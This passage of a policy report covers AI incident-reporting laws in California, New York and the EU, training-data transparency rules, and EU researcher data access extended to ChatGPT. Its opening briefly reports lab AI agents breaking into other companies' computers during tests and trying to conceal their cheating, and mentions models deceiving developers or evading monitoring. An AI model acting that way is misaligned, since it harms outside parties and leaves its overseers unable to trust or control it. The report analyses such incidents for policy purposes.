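- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour.

Only the last could apply, because nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. The agents tried to conceal their cheating, and OpenAI was testing their hacking rather than their honesty. But OpenAI could argue that the episode did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. The case for reporting Anthropic's first three incidents is weaker, because they began with a configuration error. A threshold based on unauthorised access to someone else's computers would have covered incidents at both companies.

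The EU has gone further. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported on October 14 that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests concerned "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The AI Office sent them after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report.

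The Commission has more leverage than the members of Congress who asked for similar material, because it can fine a company that withholds formally demanded information or gives a misleading answer. The fine can reach 3 percent of turnover, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $3 million for repeat violations.

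The AI Act may not cover these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. If the exemption covers all testing of unreleased models, the AI Office may have little power to investigate when companies first discover what a model can do. A break-in at another company harms someone outside the laboratory, which is a good reason to read the exemption narrowly.

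*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on December 6. Formal investigations could open that month. The public knows the general subjects of the questions, but not their wording or the companies' answers.

Outsiders also cannot tell how many incidents companies have reported under these laws, because no official summary has appeared yet. The public material so far is mainly the companies' own frameworks and reports. The major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53 made them compulsory, as the law itself acknowledges.

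### Whether federal law has replaced the state rules

Congress had not overridden the state laws by early December 2026, though members of both parties had tried to draft a bill that would. A June House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

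President Trump's December 2025 executive order raised the prospect of lawsuits against states whose AI laws the administration considers excessive, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state rules to survive the November elections, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress, but thinks a federal standard could follow.

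If a federal rule on incident reporting is at least as strict as the state's own, officials in both states can let companies follow it instead, though New York would still require copies of the reports. No such federal rule existed when Davis Polk compared the two laws. If Congress overrode the state laws without creating its own reporting duty, state officials could lose the reports just as they were beginning to accumulate.

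### Public summaries of training data

Some laws require companies to publish information, but readers may not learn much from it. California's AB 2013, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train it. The summary covers twelve topics, including where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. The EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary".

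Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, calls the first results broad and vague. OpenAI's statement lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data (made by AI), and data from human labellers and users. The same list would probably describe the data most of its competitors use. Novelists cannot learn from it whether OpenAI used their books, and regulators cannot tell which groups of people the data leave out. Still, a company could reasonably argue that such a list is a high-level summary, which is all the law asks for.

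*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three reasons why such rules fall short. The first, which it calls the specification gap, is that the required information doesn't match the law's purpose. The paper distinguishes describing a dataset from giving access to it. A company could give access by answering whether a particular document is in the dataset, releasing part of the dataset, or releasing all of it. An author worried about copyright needs at least to know whether a particular work is in the dataset, but AB 2013 requires only descriptions.

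The enforcement gap is the difficulty of checking what a company says. A model can memorise a text without repeating it, so a chatbot's failure to quote a book does not show that the book was absent from the training data. No one can find out by questioning a model whether people consented to the use of their data or what the company paid its data workers. Shen and colleagues expect that any push to check such claims may have to come from people who know the claims are wrong, such as data workers and suppliers.

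Even an accurate and relevant disclosure may change nothing, a problem called the outcome gap. Consumers may not read it, and developers may carry on as before. The paper compares AI disclosures with food nutrition labels, which have had similar problems. Casper and co-authors used the same labels as an example of cheap regulation that produces knowledge. The two papers are compatible, but the comparison suggests lawmakers should decide who will use a disclosure before deciding what goes in it.

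The EU asks for more detail than California. The Commission's template for the summary requires large companies to list the top 10 percent of the internet domains they collected from, ranked by the amount of content. This list would probably include a newspaper but not a small website, whose owner could not tell whether the company never used the site or it ranked too low.

Orr doubts that longer lists would produce accountability, because they still would not explain why a company chose its data. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, for example, run software that collects web pages, but outsiders don't know what determines the order in which it collects them. Research on such software suggests that the order can favour older, well-linked sites in English. Orr is right that a regulator investigating bias would need to know how the data was chosen. The argument is less convincing for copyright, because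 an author can do a lot just by knowing that their work was used.

xAI has challenged AB 2013 in court, arguing that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. A federal court in California rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing. If a statement as general as OpenAI's is enough to comply, it is hard to see which secret the law exposes. The objection would be stronger against a rule that required companies to disclose the dataset itself, so a law requiring more detail would probably face a more serious legal challenge.

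### AI used in AI research

None of the three laws clearly requires companies to report how much AI is speeding up their own research. The quarterly filings in California and New York cover catastrophic risk from internal use. A company could assess that risk as low and send a summary without stating how much of its research is now done by AI. METR's November assessment of Anthropic addressed this subject, but Anthropic could have declined to take part.

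In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, the proposal would give Washington a closer look at the practice while a federal task force under Jay Clayton works out the government's relationship with developers. A legal duty would prevent companies from declining to disclose, and a common format would let officials compare companies. Companies would almost certainly ask for confidentiality, for the reasons Anthropic gave when it redacted METR's assessment. Congress would therefore need to state in the law that its committees may read the filings, or they could end up in the position of the British committee that is still asking Anthropic for METR's full text.

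### The case for confidential filing

Companies are likely to be franker in a report that rivals, journalists and opposing lawyers cannot read. A description of how a model evaded monitoring could also help someone misuse the model, and a company with a 72-hour deadline has little time to decide which details are safe to publish. Nobody outside government can yet check whether filings under these laws are frank, but the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report was franker than the public one.

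Outsiders cannot check the filings, so a weakness will be found only if someone on the regulator's staff recognises it. California's Office of Emergency Services spends most of its time on disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and SB 53 does not require it to have outside specialists review the filings. New York's dedicated office and the EU's AI Office, which can consult a panel of independent scientists, are better able to notice a bad argument.

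After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for guidance on regulating the most capable models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. It called for companies to publish more about how they acquire data, their safety and security practices, their tests before release, and the effects of their models afterwards, following clear standards set by policymakers. It also recommended a system for reporting harm, whose findings existing regulators could act on, protection for whistleblowers, and a safe harbour for outside evaluators.

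SB 53 adopted much of the part about trust. It requires publication, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but it leaves out the clear standards and the safe harbour, and does not require developers to use outside evaluators. Officials therefore have limited means of checking the claims they receive. These omissions do not break a promise, because Bommasani and colleagues did not endorse any particular bill.

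Even so, confidential filings can make public statements more reliable. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. An official who has read a company's quarterly summary can compare it with what the company tells the public, as METR did with the two versions of Anthropic's risk report.

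State officials could also publish a register of incident reports, with the date, the general category and whether the case is still open. In the imagined incident, readers would then know by the middle of March 2027 that a model had deceived its developer. Journalists would ask each company whether it was responsible, and some companies might write their reports more cautiously as a result. That drawback is real but much smaller than the drawback of publishing the reports themselves, and legislators would know ten months sooner that there was an incident to ask about.

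## The European right of researchers to request platform data

Laws in California and New York, and the EU's AI Act, require companies to send reports to officials. Article 40 of another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), gives outside researchers a right to data from the largest online platforms and search engines if they study "systemic risks", such as illegal content or harm to elections, children and mental health. In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to the services covered, with effect from January 2027.

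Researchers had relied on tools that platforms could withdraw at any time. Twitter, now X, ended free data access for academics in 2023. The following year, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram (Boutopoulou, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, 2026). The EU had already adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA) in October 2022, but the loss of these tools left researchers with fewer other ways to get platform data.

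### Public and non-public data

Article 40 treats data that anyone can see differently from data that only the platform holds.

| | Publicly accessible data | Non-public data |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Public posts and comments | Users' viewing histories, tests of new features |
| Who may apply | Researchers, including those at non-profits | Researchers who belong to a research organisation |
| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base |

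Researchers apply directly to the platform for public data, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator. This avoids a long official procedure, but it also lets a company judge applications to study its own service. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, reports that researchers faced inconsistent forms, stalled requests and poor data in the first year.

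### How to request non-public data

A vetted researcher is someone whom a regulator has approved to receive non-public data for a particular project. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) contains the detailed rules, which took effect in late October 2025. Applicants have to provide:

- proof that they belong to a university or other research organisation;
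- a declaration that they are independent of relevant commercial interests, and details of their funding;
- an explanation of which data they need, why, and for how long;
- an assessment of the privacy and security risks, and a plan to reduce them;
- a commitment to publish their results free of charge.

The research must also help people understand a systemic risk in the EU or assess a platform's measures to reduce one. Researchers may apply through the regulator in their own country, but the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides. In September 2025, that country was Ireland for 15 of the 25 services covered, according to Coimisiún na Meán (2025).

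If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that sets a deadline and the conditions of access. For sensitive data, the regulator can require a secure environment, where researchers analyse the records without taking copies away and the operator logs what they do.

The platform can ask for changes to the request on two grounds: it does not have the data, for example because of encryption, or sharing them may seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, including trade secrets. It must then propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose. Commercial concerns can justify stricter conditions but not an automatic refusal. The regulator rules on the objection. A platform that disagrees can ask for mediation at its own expense, but the regulator does not have to take part.

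| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Regulator decides on the application | 80 working days, or longer if it gives reasons |
| Platform asks for changes | 15 days |
| Regulator rules on the changes | 15 days |
| Platform asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| Mediation begins | 20 working days |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days |

If every stage takes the full standard time, the process lasts 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, or nearly eight months. A court case could make it longer. According to the Irish law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a platform that thinks a researcher isn't entitled to any data may need to challenge the request in Ireland as soon as it arrives.

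### What researchers may publish

The detailed rules give platforms no right to approve researchers' findings, and a platform may not add its own restrictions on how researchers process personal data. The regulator must publish a summary of each request it sends, including the topic, the data and the conditions of access. Outsiders can therefore read the main access terms, whereas the contracts behind Anthropic's voluntary pilot are not public.

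Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, expect contracts to stop researchers from sharing platform data outside their team, which would make the results hard for peer reviewers to check. They also think an ordinary journal article may be unsuitable for some extremely sensitive data. To allow the results to be checked, the regulator could approve a second team to repeat the analysis in the same secure environment.

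### The first applications

A team of two computer scientists and a lawyer from two Dutch universities, including Goanta and Iamnitchi, wanted to study how paid promotion on TikTok affected Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research tool did not reliably provide, and for non-public material such as user-reported posts and TikTok's internal moderation guidelines. They applied on October 28, 2025, the day the EU's application website opened, and Coimisiún na Meán rejected the application on February 19, 2026.

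The application failed five of the seven conditions. The researchers had not proved that they worked at their universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. They had also said too little about their independence, data security, choice of data and plans for publication. Two of them had taken part in an earlier pilot to work out how Article 40 should operate, so inexperience is only part of the explanation. The regulator did not publish its guidance for applicants until the month of the rejection.

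Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They had treated their data application like a request for research funding, when it was a legal procedure that needed help from their universities' lawyers, data protection officers and security staff. They accept that data this sensitive needs strict safeguards. But large universities will probably find these demands easier to meet, and projects involving several universities may also need contracts between them.

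Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, mostly for social media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Some concerned AI features. On September 16, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference that regulators had not approved any applications for non-public data, according to Bruns's notes on the talk, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). By then the standard 80 working days had passed for all 49 applications, so any that researchers had not withdrawn must have been refused or delayed.

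The non-profit AlgorithmWatch said in a press release that it had requested data through vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, draw readers away from news sites. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access for this investigation, but the press release mentions only the request. If Weller was right, the vetted route had produced no studies for policymakers almost a year after it opened.

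Researchers also struggle to name the data they want, because they can't see what a platform holds. Platforms must publish data catalogues to help, but Weller found these superficial. The catalogues don't have to be complete, and researchers may request unlisted data.

### Enforcement against X, Meta and TikTok

The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA, or accept binding commitments instead (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Commission's main cases on researcher access so far have concerned public data.

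In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. Two of the three breaches concerned X's blue check marks and its archive of advertisements. The third was obstructing access to public data. The Commission found that X's terms of service barred eligible researchers from collecting this data themselves, including with automated tools. A researcher in the EU can thus have a legal right that overrides a platform's terms, a right that American researchers who test AI models mostly lack.

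In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also breached the duty to share public data. It objected to burdensome procedures and tools that often left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data. On November 30, 2026, it accepted binding commitments from Meta in a related part of the case. These make it easier for users to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Commission did not mention researchers in the announcement, so the commitments do not appear to settle the complaint about data access. That complaint had no clear public outcome for TikTok either.

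The case against X shows that the Commission is willing to enforce researchers' rights, but a fine does not give anyone the data. A researcher who needed posts from X during an election may have no use for them two years later.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

The strictest DSA rules apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them. On August 31, 2026, it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine put the number of EU users of ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million, more than three times the threshold.

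The law has no category for AI chatbots. ChatGPT qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web. Many conversations involve no search, however, and commentators disagree about whether the designation covers them. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) reports that the designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not the part that talks. Vermeulen and Lemoine read the decision as making no such separation. They compare it with the designation of Snapchat, which the Commission based on the app's social network rather than its private messages.

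This could decide whether a data request for research on users in crisis succeeds, because someone who confides suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT may never trigger a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function could count as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must assess along with those of its search service. Their argument is reasonable, since people use both through the same product, but it remains untested. OpenAI could reply that the Commission knew about the chat function and chose to designate a search engine.

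The detailed rules list examples of data that researchers can request from platforms. Applied to ChatGPT, they suggest requests for:

- the results of tests that OpenAI ran before it released a feature;
- records of when and how it changed its safeguards;
- data on how ChatGPT chooses, ranks and cites its sources;
- data on how it targets advertisements, which OpenAI is introducing in Europe;
- the histories of what individual users asked and saw.

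All but the last could be useful without revealing anyone's conversations. For example, if the designation covers ChatGPT's answers about suicide, a vetted researcher could ask for the failure rates before and after the 2025 update, which OpenAI left out of its announcement, and the test data behind them. OpenAI might object that details of its safeguards would help people evade them. That would be a good reason to require a secure environment, but not to withhold the two rates.

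OpenAI's European company is in Ireland, so Coimisiún na Meán would probably decide on a researcher's request. If a researcher applied on January 4, 2027, and every stage took the full standard time, the data would arrive around the end of August. The right would still offer researchers something that neither Anthropic's pilot nor the AI Act does, because OpenAI could not choose who studied it and the results would have to be public. It would not cover rival chatbots unless the Commission designated them too or they were part of a service it had already designated.

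### Why private chats are harder to share

The simpler right to public data will probably be of little use for studying ChatGPT. On a social network, many people can see the same post and a researcher can return to it later, but ChatGPT writes each answer for one person, and usually nobody else sees it. The main exceptions are conversations that users have made public, like those in the ShareChat collection.

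Unlike people who post publicly, people who confide in a chatbot generally do not expect an audience. Their chats may also describe friends or relatives who have never used the service. As OpenAI argued in its copyright case, removing names does not make such a conversation safe to share. EU data protection law has extra rules for information about health, sexuality, religion and political opinions, all of which come up in chats. A researcher who requests such data must identify a legal basis for using them and show that the project needs them.

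Researchers will find it especially hard to show that they need the data when the harm is rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05 percent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a researcher would need a random sample of about two million messages to find 1,000 of them. Nearly all of the sample would be irrelevant, and many of the messages would be private. OpenAI could instead supply only the messages that its own system had flagged, but the researcher could not then discover what the system missed.

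As a compromise, researchers could run their own detector over the two million messages in a secure environment and read only the ones it flagged, along with a small random sample of the rest. The rules require the environment to have enough computing power for the project, and platforms may not block standard analysis tools unless the regulator's request allows it. The researchers could then publish an estimate that did not depend on OpenAI's detector, without reading most of the chats.

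The users would still not have agreed to take part. Weller recommends combining DSA requests with data donations, in which people give researchers their own records. Donors may hold back their most sensitive chats, but researchers could use the rest to correct obvious errors in a detector. They could then ask a regulator to let them run it on the chats of people who had not volunteered.
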